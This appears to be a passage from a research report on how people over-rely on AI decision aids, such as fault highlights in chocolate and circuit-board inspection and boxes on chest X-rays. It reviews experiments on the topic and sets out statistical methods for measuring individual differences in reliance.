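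In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following a line is much less work than solving the maze. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. Another 170 participants received the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. In an exploratory study, 15 participants saw the path turn blue after it went through a wall, and they accepted no wrong suggestions.

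Rewards also affected over-reliance. In a study with 114 participants, each person solved half of the mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents, and they over-relied less when the bonus was higher. This result is the most useful for understanding differences between people, because the same individuals changed their behaviour within a session. Someone who accepts wrong suggestions for one cent may still have the ability and inclination to check them.

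The maze results apply only partly to inspection. In the maze experiments, a path through a wall proved that the suggestion was wrong, and a right suggestion always came with a right path. When an inspector finds no defect in the highlighted part of a chocolate mould, this shows only that one spot is intact, and there may still be a defect elsewhere. Making the highlight easier to check would help people confirm correct detections, but searching the rest of the mould would take just as much work. Easier checking might even tempt inspectors to stop there, because the check would take even less effort compared with the search. The finding that easily checked explanations reduce over-reliance may therefore not hold for misplaced highlights.

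Some evidence from a medical task suggests that the effort of checking affects how much people rely on AI. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with an AI's help. Text explanations led to considerable over-reliance, and adding saliency maps reduced it, possibly because a map, unlike a fluent sentence, gives readers a place to check. The result concerns wrong advice in general, so it does not show what happens when the advice is right and the map is wrong.

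Weighing benefits against drawbacks may not explain all early stopping. In an earlier experiment by Moher, conspicuous items that were never the target also made people stop sooner and miss more targets, although these items gave no information about where to look. In a 2023 experiment by Kunar and Watson, which Moher and colleagues also cite, some participants were told to ignore the marks completely. Wrong marks caused fewer errors in this group than among people given other instructions, but the marks still influenced the group somewhat. Inspectors may therefore differ partly because a bright box disrupts some people's search more than others', which better information or a higher reward would not necessarily change.

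### When stopping counts as over-reliance

Under the definition used so far, inspectors over-rely whenever they stop at a misplaced highlight and miss a fault that a search would have found. This definition is useful for counting errors, but it doesn't measure whether the search would have been worth making, which nobody can know beforehand for a single image. Müller and colleagues, following the human-factors researcher Neville Moray, call for a standard of optimal checking.

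The calculation above can help judge whether searching at empty highlights is worthwhile. A search takes about four seconds, roughly the time that participants in the second chocolate experiment spent on an intact mould without highlights. An inspector needs about 13 seconds of searching for each fault found if half of the empty highlights have a fault behind them, and about five and a half minutes if only one in 50 does. Few employers would object to spending 13 seconds to find a broken chocolate bar, but many would object to five minutes, which would be well worthwhile for finding a tumour. Inspectors who stop at every empty highlight may therefore be over-relying on the highlights in one workplace and doing their job sensibly in another.

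The same standard can show that people check too much. Müller and colleagues cite research in which participants in psychology experiments put accuracy before speed even when the rewards favoured speed. Laboratory volunteers may therefore search longer than a sensible employee would, and a study that treats the longest search as ideal would give the highest ratings to participants who waste the most time.

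How much an inspector should rely on an aid also depends on skill. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time, but they were more accurate without it. The task was fairly easy, so it made sense for them to rely little on the aid. Relying on it so little could have been a mistake on a harder task or for a less capable person.

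Research on aided detection has worked out an optimal standard in more detail. It mostly deals with aids that give a verdict without a location, so it concerns how people use verdicts and not how they use highlights. In a signal detection task, people judge uncertain evidence and report a signal, such as a fault, when the evidence is stronger than some cutoff. A verdict of "faulty" should make them lower the cutoff, so that weaker evidence is enough, and a verdict of "intact" should make them raise it. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 paper from this line of research, gives the formula. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff is

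c* = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the probability of a fault given the aid's verdict, and d′ measures how well the person can tell faulty from intact items unaided. A cutoff of zero favours neither answer. If a verdict of "faulty" means that there is a fault in 93 per cent of cases, the best cutoff is −1.3 for someone with a d′ of 2 and −2.6 for someone with a d′ of 1. If it means only a 60 per cent chance, the best cutoffs are −0.2 and −0.4. People should thus defer much more to a reliable aid, especially if they are not good at the task themselves.

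People tend to defer less than this. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared the performance of people using a 93 per cent reliable aid with seven statistical models of how someone might combine its advice with their own judgement, because people with such aids often perform worse than an ideal combination of the two would. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) examined one explanation from earlier research, the "sluggish contingent cutoff" strategy, in which a person moves the cutoff in the right direction after each verdict from the aid, but not far enough.

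The shortfall seems to be larger when people have to search. In Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people using an aid performed far below the optimum, and the gap was larger than in earlier experiments with abstract stimuli. This fits the second chocolate experiment, where people who saw only the verdict would have made fewer errors if they had always accepted it.

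*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and task difficulty and aid reliability varied between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the optimum, and it was furthest below when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult. According to the formula, people should move their cutoff most in these conditions, so someone who makes the same modest adjustment to every aid would lose the most accuracy there.

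Difficulty can still affect how people use an aid. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants who classified shapes were more influenced by an aid when the task was hard. Valid cues made their decisions more efficient, particularly in hard tasks, but this gain was clearer when they worked with one type of aid at a time than when aids of different reliability alternated at random. People may need a stable system before they can adapt to it, which is a reason to be careful with strategies measured while participants are still learning how reliable an AI is.

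The optimum in this research takes only accuracy into account. An inspector who makes an unnecessary search and reaches the right answer loses nothing, and one who saves effort but makes a few errors gets no credit. The optimum is therefore a good standard for judging whether someone combined the available evidence well, but a poor one for judging whether they should have gathered more. To judge that, a study has to put a value on the effort of searching. Vasconcelos and colleagues used one possible way to do this in an experiment with 76 participants. They adapted a method from research on mental effort to measure how much money explanations were worth to the participants, who valued explanations more when they were easy to understand or the maze was hard.

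No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have grouped inspectors by the rule they follow when given both a verdict and a highlight. The evidence on how individuals use highlights still comes mainly from Dresden. Two further studies there used chocolate to test other ways of stopping early.

### Further faults and borderline faults

In the main chocolate experiments, a mould had no more than one fault, so participants could stop searching once they found it. Products often have several faults. According to the prediction in the DFG project description, people would rely too much on highlights when there were faults besides the highlighted one. Müller, Mangold, Ott and Schmidt tested this in the experiment with partly highlighted faults mentioned earlier, and presented the results at a German psychology conference in 2023. A small subset of participants stopped searching early, which Müller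 and colleagues compare to "satisfaction of search", radiologists' tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding the first.

This behaviour differs from stopping at an empty highlight because these people had found a real fault. Whether they were wrong to stop depends on the purpose of the inspection. If one fault is enough to discard the mould, there is no reason to look for another, and every rule in the first table except "ignore the AI" allows people to stop once the highlight shows a fault. If the inspector has to list every fault, for example so that a technician can repair a circuit board, each unmarked fault is a potential error. A habit learned in one job could persist in the other and do harm there.

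The study is the best indication so far that some people adopt a distinct strategy while most do not. It is weak evidence of how many do, because Müller and colleagues do not report the subset's size or the criterion for belonging to it. A small subset could also arise partly by chance if each person saw few moulds with unmarked faults.

Another shortcut is to use the heatmap without inspecting the original image. In a 2025 study by Müller, people decided whether to discard faulty chocolate and rated how severe the fault was. Müller expected heatmaps to make people discard more chocolate in general. Instead, the heatmaps biased decisions in either direction, depending on the fault, and only when people took this shortcut.

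None of the five rules covers a person who views only the heatmap, because they all assume that people judge a fault correctly once they look at it. This person looks at the right place, but through a coloured overlay that may make a faint fault look worse or a striking one look milder. Correcting this also takes less work than searching a whole mould, since one look at the original may be enough.

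It is too early to conclude that looking at the original protects people from the bias, because participants chose whether to look. Those who did may have been more careful in general or more certain of their own standards. They may also have looked mainly at images where the heatmap seemed doubtful. An experiment could test whether looking itself reduces the bias by requiring some participants, chosen at random, to view the original before deciding.

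## How to measure whether someone has cut back their own analysis

To measure how far highlights have led each inspector to cut back their own analysis, a study needs to compare how much of a circuit board they examine when the AI gives only a verdict with how much they examine when it adds a highlight. The second figure is not enough by itself, because an inspector who examines half of the board when there is a highlight may never examine more than half. The comparison condition should include the verdict because a verdict may shorten the search by itself, and comparing highlights with no AI at all would mix the two effects.

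### Setting up the comparison

Everyone should see the same images, or sets of images that are equally difficult and contain the same AI errors. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) instead drew 50 cases at random for each participant, because they wanted to study how the AI's accuracy affects people's decisions. Participants had to predict a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, and the AI was by chance more accurate for some participants than for others. Among the 200 people who worked with an AI, its accuracy accounted for 28 per cent of the differences in their own accuracy. Part of this came from the AI being better at one task than the other, but the link was also strong within each task. A ranking of the participants by these scores would therefore partly reflect which cases they happened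 to get.

Practice and fatigue are harder to deal with. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with highlights and the other half finish with them. This corrects the group average but not individual scores. Suppose that highlights have no effect, but everyone searches for 0.4 seconds less in the second half of the session. People who get highlights second will seem to have cut back by 0.4 seconds, and people who get them first will seem to search 0.4 seconds longer with highlights. The average change is zero, which is correct, but two identical inspectors who did the conditions in opposite orders will appear to differ by 0.8 seconds.

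Short blocks in the order "with AI, without, without, with" cancel out a steady drift in each person's performance, although habits from one block may carry over into the next. With only two long blocks, researchers should compare each person with others who had the same order. They should also compare people who had the same image sets with and without AI, because if one set is harder, swapping the sets between groups corrects the average but not each person's score.

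The study also needs enough misplaced highlights, because these are the trials in which a shortened search leads to a missed fault. (The next section covers how many are enough.) Raising their share is the easiest way to get more, but it changes the behaviour being measured. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, people searched for longer when the circles were less reliable. A longer study or a second session adds misplaced highlights without raising their share. False alarms, where there is no fault to find, can also help. An inspector who has just found nothing at a highlight cannot yet know whether the fault is elsewhere or does not exist, so both kinds of trial show how soon that person stops searching.

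Instructions can also change the result. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments with mammograms in which a mild warning about the drawbacks of computer marks did little to change how people searched, but an explicit instruction not to use the marks reduced errors when the marks were wrong. Researchers who want to know what people do without prompting should therefore describe the AI to everyone in the same neutral words and avoid recommending a strategy.

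### What gaze shows

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, usually dozens of times a second, so researchers can add up the time spent inside and outside the highlight. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe did this early on, with 47 lay observers in two experiments, in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012). CAD software marks suspicious places in medical images. According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, people with CAD spent much more time on the marked areas and less time searching the rest. Drew told the site that the gain on marked targets roughly equalled the loss on unmarked ones, so the marks brought no net benefit. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy might have concluded that people ignored the marks, even though the marks had changed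 how they searched.

Time spent outside the highlight is the most direct measure of a person's own analysis. As in the chocolate factory, it is clearest on intact items, because finding a fault cannot cut the search short. Total decision time is a poor substitute. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study of colon CT scans in which CAD drew radiologists' eyes to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on the scans. Time spent on an empty box can also hide a drop in search elsewhere, as the first chocolate experiment showed.

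Another measure is coverage, the share of the image the person looked at. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, divided the lungs in chest X-rays into small squares and counted how many the gaze crossed, allowing for the width of sharp vision. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box, but took 4.9 seconds longer overall and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which AI support reduced coverage of the breast while accuracy improved. Highlights can therefore widen the search, and lower coverage does not always mean more errors.

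The individual results are more revealing than the average. Each cell in the table gives the figure without boxes, then the figure with them. Coverage is the median for images with a correct box. Matsumoto and colleagues do not report images with misplaced boxes separately, so the figures for these are the totals minus the other groups.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
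| Lung area covered | 68.0% → 85.5% | 46.8% → 52.9% | 62.4% → 73.9% |
| Nodules found, correct box (96 images) | 69.8% → 83.3% | 82.3% → 99.0% | 63.5% → 85.4% |
| Nodules found, misplaced box (12 images) | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Nodules found, no box (12 images) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Healthy image judged correctly despite a box (12 images) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |

Radiologist 2 apparently found none of the 12 nodules when the box was in the wrong place, after finding eight of them without boxes. The other two radiologists did no worse with misplaced boxes. Yet Radiologist 2's measured coverage rose with boxes, as everyone's did, because the gaze analysis included only correctly marked images. To detect a shortened search, researchers therefore have to analyse gaze on the trials where the highlight is wrong.

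The table also shows why a baseline matters. Radiologist 2 searched the smallest share of the lungs both with and without boxes. Without the baseline, a reader might blame the boxes for the narrow search, because Radiologist 2 also followed them most often. Radiologist 2 still found the most nodules when there were no boxes, partly because this radiologist was readier to report them. Radiologist 2 wrongly reported nodules in 37 per cent of healthy images, compared with 5 and 3 per cent for the others.

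These comparisons are only suggestive. All three radiologists had the boxes in the first session, so the boxes may not be the only reason they took longer and looked more widely then. There were only 12 images of each kind of error. The tracker also lost gaze data for 22 of Radiologist 1's 96 correctly marked images in the session without boxes, but for none in the session with them. Matsumoto and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only images with usable data from both sessions, and other studies of individuals should do the same.

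A third gaze measure is whether the person looked at the fault. If they missed it without looking at it, they did not search far enough. If they looked at it and still passed the item, as happened on some trials in the chocolate factory, they either failed to notice the fault or decided that it was harmless. The longer they looked, the more likely it is that they made a decision, but there is no clear cutoff. Highlights may cause both kinds of miss, for example if someone who finds no fault in the highlighted box then scans the rest of the image only quickly.

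People can also notice a fault without looking straight at it. On X-rays without boxes, Radiologist 2 missed fewer than a fifth of the nodules, but the tracker recorded almost no time on the nodule in a quarter of the images. Some of this difference may be tracking error. The result also depends on how much space around the fault counts as "looked at". Matsumoto and colleagues added a margin of about 1.1 degrees of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A wider margin would reclassify some failures to search as failures to notice, so it is worth checking whether the ranking of participants changes with the margin.

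### Decisions before and after the AI's answer

Gaze does not show how much weight people give to the AI once they have looked. The simplest measure of that weight is how often they agree with the AI, but the same agreement rate can produce very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person follows it in two thirds of cases. With 12 cases, the person could follow all eight correct recommendations and get everything right, or follow the four wrong ones and only four of the correct ones, and get eight cases wrong.

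Splitting the figure by whether the AI was right is a clear improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. This does not show that people had become better at telling good advice from bad, because they overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

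Agreement with the AI does not show whether someone followed it or would have given the same answer anyway. In a two-step study, participants decide by themselves, see the AI's answer and then decide again. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a similar procedure in radiology, a US Food and Drug Administration requirement that readers view an image without computer-aided detection (CAD) before they use it.

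Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for two-step studies in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

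Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on both. The table shows results for an invented inspector who judges 200 boards with only the AI's verdict and 200 equally difficult boards with highlights. The inspector's first answers are equally good for both sets.

| First answer | AI verdict | Boards in each half | Right in the end, verdict only | Right in the end, with highlights |
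|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 168 | 168 |

When the inspector sees only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 18/24 = 0.75. With highlights, the first ratio rises to 36/40 = 0.90 and the second falls to 12/24 = 0.50. The inspector is right on 84 per cent of boards in both cases, so accuracy alone would not show the change. Highlights have made this inspector more willing to switch to the AI's verdict, whether or not it is right.

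Real explanations can have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanations. The size of both effects is very uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the rise in AI reliance and 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the fall in self-reliance.

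The ratios have a serious gap because they classify only the AI's verdict as right or wrong, and the verdict can be right even when the highlight is misplaced. Suppose an inspector overlooks a missing capacitor and answers "intact". The AI then says "faulty" but highlights a sound chip. The inspector checks the chip, finds nothing and keeps the first answer. Relative AI reliance falls, as if the inspector had relied too little on the AI, although the mistake came from relying on the highlight to locate the fault. If the inspector had first spotted the missing capacitor, but then saw the sound chip, began to doubt and switched to "intact", neither ratio would count the error, because both the first answer and the AI's verdict were right.

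The remedy is to calculate relative AI reliance separately for correct and misplaced highlights, and also to measure how often inspectors who correctly answer "faulty" at first keep that answer when the AI gives the correct verdict but misplaces the highlight.

Comparing people is also difficult because the boards that count towards the ratios depend on the inspector. In each half of the example, only 64 of the 200 boards count towards either ratio. An expert whose first answer is almost always right may have only a few errors for the AI to correct, probably on the hardest boards, while a novice's ratio will include many easier ones. The expert's score will therefore be less precise, and a difference between the two scores may reflect the boards as much as the people.

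### What a forced first answer changes

The two-step method has a more basic problem as a measure of whether people cut back their own analysis, because it makes them do that analysis before they see the highlight. An inspector who would normally check only the highlighted area has already searched the board by the time the highlight appears. The ratios measure how this inspector uses the AI after searching, not whether they would have searched without being made to. Other participants may guess quickly because they know the AI's answer is coming, so their first answers will underestimate what they can do alone.

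Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer participants had taken over their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people become attached to a choice they have thought about, but people who take longer could instead have better reasons for their answer. The paper describes earlier experiments in which a two-step procedure reduced agreement with the AI, improved the joint performance of people and AI, or reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did. Such a procedure is useful in a workplace, but awkward as a neutral measure of over-reliance because it can change the behaviour being measured.

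Their own study was meant to compare ways of presenting explanations. Participants recruited online saw data on 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI with 73 per cent accuracy then gave its prediction. Depending on the group, participants saw this prediction alone or with an explanation in the form of coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text. The analysis covers 283 people.

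In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid a test in one of the explanations, which told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the hidden instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. At first, the researchers thought almost nobody had taken the study seriously.

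The rest of the data did not support this. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the AI's suggestion to 72.3 per cent after it. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds. The hidden test was in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across the study, people took only about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have read explanations mainly when they had a reason to, so failing the test in such an easy case is weak evidence of how they treat an explanation that contradicts them.

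Two-step data can also show how selective people are in changing their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong, giving the group a relative AI reliance of 0.48 and a relative self-reliance of 0.66. Some people also consistently took longer than others to consider the AI's suggestion. Differences between participants accounted for about a quarter of the variation in time that remained after the statistical model adjusted for the type of explanation, agreement with the AI and the other measured factors. However, these times can't distinguish slow readers from careful ones.

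For inspection, it makes sense to show the AI's verdict and highlight from the start of each main trial, and to measure each person's unaided skill on separate images. Two-step trials, in which people answer once before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards, can come at the end, where they can't influence the main result. Researchers could also randomly assign some participants to a two-step version to find out how much giving a first answer changes their behaviour.

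### Self-reports and behaviour

Asking people how they searched is much cheaper than tracking their eyes, but they may be unable to answer. In an experiment reported in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked, but they did no better than when they guessed. An inspector who reports checking the whole board may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

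Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recorded both what people did and what they said they did. Their 208 participants, recruited online, judged eight factual claims with the help of an AI that gave the correct verdict on half of them. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and ticked the sources they had based that decision on.

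| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Said they had used the documents, average share of decisions | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |

People with explanations were much less likely to open all the documents, yet they reported using the documents about as often. The two rows are compatible, since someone who opened one document out of two could truthfully say that it had influenced the decision. Opening all the documents is also a strict standard, because a person who skipped one of 16 would fail it. Even so, the clicks show a reduction in checking that researchers would have missed if they had relied on the questionnaire alone. The reduction did no obvious damage, as people with and without explanations used wrong predictions about equally often (in 32 to 39 per cent of cases).

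Clicks and mouse movements are a useful substitute for gaze when researchers can hide parts of the material. For example, an inspection program could blur a board and sharpen only the area under the mouse. This would make searching slower and more deliberate, so the method itself might discourage people from looking beyond the highlight. People can also open a document without reading it, just as they can look at a fault without noticing it.

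The study's results on trust need more careful interpretation. After the task, participants answered ten questions on topics such as the AI's honesty and competence. Across all participants, the correlation between trust and how often they used the AI's predictions was 0.425. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive relationship, 0 is none and −1 is a perfect negative one.) But Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups: −0.35 with uncertainty explanations, −0.17 with verdict explanations and −0.35 without explanations.

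The overall correlation can be positive when the correlation within each group is negative, but only if some groups have both much more trust and much more agreement than others. Here average trust ranged only from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and average agreement only from 51.8 to 57.8 per cent. With such small differences, the overall correlation would have to be close to the correlations within the groups, which were about −0.3, so the published figures cannot all be right.

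The three negative figures average −0.29, the paper's overall correlation between trust and the reported use of evidence. They probably belong to that pair of measures and were mislabelled, though only the original data could confirm this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, includes a later version of the paper with the same figures. That version calls the trust scale "subjective reliance", which could confuse readers because the scale measures attitudes rather than what people did.

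If the positive correlation is correct, trust accounts for about 18 per cent of the differences in how often people used the AI's predictions, which is too little for trust ratings to replace a measure of behaviour. It is also unclear whether trust led people to use the predictions, because participants rated their trust after the task and may have inferred it from how often they had agreed with the AI. The correlation also does not distinguish between following right and wrong predictions, so people who trusted the AI more might have recognised more of the right ones.

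The reported use of evidence was linked more straightforwardly to behaviour. In an additional analysis in Sun's thesis, participants used the AI's prediction in 50 per cent of decisions where they said they had used the documents, and in 64 per cent of the others. Reading the documents may have made them more critical, or they may have turned to the documents when they already had doubts.

Questionnaires are still the best way to find out what people believe about the AI. Eye tracking can show that two inspectors stopped searching after an empty highlight, but not that one was tired and the other thought an empty highlight always meant a false alarm. Asking inspectors to estimate how often the fault is outside the highlight, as Moher and colleagues did at the end of their experiment, can help distinguish these cases. The question should come after the last trial, because participants would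 otherwise learn from it that highlights can be misplaced.

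## How to tell real differences from chance

Inspectors' scores in a study of highlights will differ by chance even if the inspectors all behave alike. One such score is the share of faults an inspector misses when the highlight is misplaced, which averaged 54 per cent in the second chocolate experiment. Suppose that 30 people each have exactly that chance of missing a fault, and that each sees 15 trials with a misplaced highlight. They will miss about eight faults on average, but the luckiest will typically miss about four and the unluckiest about 12. Their error rates would then range from about 27 to 80 per cent, and a reader could easily mistake this spread for proof that they used different strategies.

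### How much of the spread is real

The standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from their average, and its square is called the variance. In the example, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Müller and colleagues report 27.4 points, so their participants must have differed by more than luck. The real variance between people, V, follows from three numbers:

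V = (n s² − m(1 − m)) / (n − 1)

Here m is the mean error rate, s is the observed standard deviation and n is the number of trials per person. The observed variance s² equals V plus the average variance due to chance. For a person with a true error rate of p, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/n, which averages (m(1 − m) − V)/n across people. Substituting this average and solving for V gives the formula.

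For misplaced highlights, V = (15 × 0.0751 − 0.2483)/14 = 0.0627, so the real standard deviation is 25 points. Measurement reliability, the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences, is V/s² = 0.84. The table also includes the same trials in the verdict-only block. Its last two rows and the other calculations on the chocolate data below are new, based on the means and standard deviations that Müller and colleagues published.

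| | With misplaced highlights | Verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate (m) | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| Observed standard deviation (s) | 27.4 points | 18.4 points |
| Real standard deviation (√V) | 25.0 points | 14.7 points |
| Measurement reliability (V/s²) | 0.84 | 0.63 |

So people differed a great deal in how often they missed faults when the highlight was misplaced. A person one standard deviation below the average miss rate would miss 29 per cent of these faults, and a person one standard deviation above it would miss 79 per cent. With only 30 participants, the real standard deviation could be from about 18 to 36 points, but even 18 points would be a large difference between colleagues.

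The formula treats a person's trials as tosses of the same biased coin, which is only roughly true. If everyone sees the same mix of easy and hard faults, luck has less influence than the formula assumes, and the real differences between people are larger than it estimates. This matters most for the first chocolate experiment, where bubbles were easy to see and fractures were not. The formula's reliability estimate for that experiment, 0.61 from nine trials per person, is probably too low.

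Other departures from the formula's assumptions make the differences look larger than they are. If half the participants had harder moulds in their highlighted trials than the other half did, the formula counts the effect as a difference between people. It does the same with any effect of block order, and with a spell of tiredness that causes several errors in a row, although the person might do better the next day. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that emotions such as trust often drive reliance, and it uses a Markov model, in which a person's current state depends on the previous one. If that is right, a bad experience with one highlight can affect the next few decisions, so the trials are not independent.

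Researchers who have the raw data can check reliability more directly by giving each person two scores, one from the odd-numbered trials and one from the even-numbered trials. If the two scores correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.72 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.84. This method also works for search times, which the formula for V cannot handle because they are not right or wrong. It would show how much of the gradual variation in search times at the chocolate factory was real.

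### One inspector's highlight harm

An inspector's highlight harm is their error rate with misplaced highlights minus their error rate with the verdict alone, so chance variation in either rate affects it. In the second chocolate experiment, chance adds a variance of about 0.0124 to each error rate, or about 0.0248 to the difference. The square root of 0.0248 gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is the typical distance between an inspector's measured harm and their true harm.

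Misplaced highlights did an average of 25 points of harm. For an inspector whose own result was 25 points, the 95 per cent range runs from about −6 to 56 points, so the highlights may have done this person no harm or may have more than doubled their errors. An employer could not use one inspector's score to decide whether that person needs training. The average is much more certain because the luck of 30 people largely cancels out.

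More trials help, but slowly. The table assumes equal numbers of trials with and without highlights, and misplaced highlights in 10 per cent of all trials, as in the experiment.

| Misplaced-highlight trials per block | All trials per block | Reliability of the error rate with highlights | Standard error of one person's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 0.84 | 16 points |
| 30 | 300 | 0.91 | 11 points |
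| 60 | 600 | 0.95 | 8 points |
| 150 | 1,500 | 0.98 | 5 points |

A researcher can gain some precision without adding trials. In the verdict-only block, the 15 trials labelled "misplaced highlight" look exactly like the 70 correct detections, so the researcher can calculate the baseline from all 85. This reduces the standard error of the harm from 16 to about 12 points, but the faults in the two conditions then match slightly less closely.

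How much the harm really differs between people depends on whether those who miss many faults with the verdict alone also miss many with misplaced highlights. If the two true error rates are unrelated, the real standard deviation of the harm is 29 points and its reliability is 0.77. With a correlation of 0.5, they are 22 points and 0.66, and with 0.8 they are 16 points and 0.51. Even with a perfect correlation, the standard deviation would be 10 points, because people's error rates varied more with highlights than without. This suggests that highlights affected some people more than others, although 30 participants are too few to be sure that the spread really grew. The experiment's public data would show which correlation is right.

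### Why a strong effect can rank people badly

If misplaced highlights raised every inspector's error rate by exactly 25 points, every competent experiment would find the effect, but a ranking of inspectors by measured harm would reflect only chance. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* that researchers use "reliable" in two conflicting senses. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, which is easier when people hardly differ. Researchers who compare individuals call a score reliable if it puts people in the same order each time, which requires that people differ.

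One study tested seven well-known laboratory tasks on three groups of students (154 in all) and retested them about three weeks later. The tasks' main effects had reliabilities between 0 and 0.82, on a scale where 0.6 usually counts as good and 0.8 as excellent. In one task, people had to identify either a large letter or the small letters it was made of. On average, they responded faster to the large letter by about the same amount in both sessions, but the reliability of this advantage was zero. The same students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91.

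Subtracting one score from another is one reason real differences between people are hard to tell from chance. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow between other arrows that point the same way or the opposite way. In one group of students, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 in these two conditions, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtraction removes people's consistent differences in general speed but keeps the chance variation from both conditions.

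The loss is small when one of the two conditions produces hardly any errors. In the second chocolate experiment, people made errors on only 1.9 per cent of correctly highlighted faults. With 70 trials in each condition, the highlight benefit has a standard error of about 6 points and a reliability of about 0.8. However, each person's benefit then nearly equals their error rate with the verdict alone, so ranking people by benefit would mostly show who finds faults poorly without highlights, and very little about how people use highlights.

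Of the tasks Hedge and colleagues tested, the Posner cueing task is the most like using a highlight. An arrow points to one of two boxes, and people press a key when a target appears in either box. The arrow was right 80 per cent of the time, and participants knew this. Individual differences in how much a wrong arrow slowed people down had a reliability of 0.70 over three weeks, or 0.56 without one unusual participant. This gives some reason to expect lasting differences in how strongly a cue draws people. But the task had 128 trials with a wrong arrow, more than eight times the number of misplaced highlights in the chocolate experiment. It also measured delays of fractions of a second in people who kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, whereas an inspector decides whether to keep searching. To retest highlight harm itself, researchers would have to bring the same inspectors back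 after some weeks and show them new images of equal difficulty.

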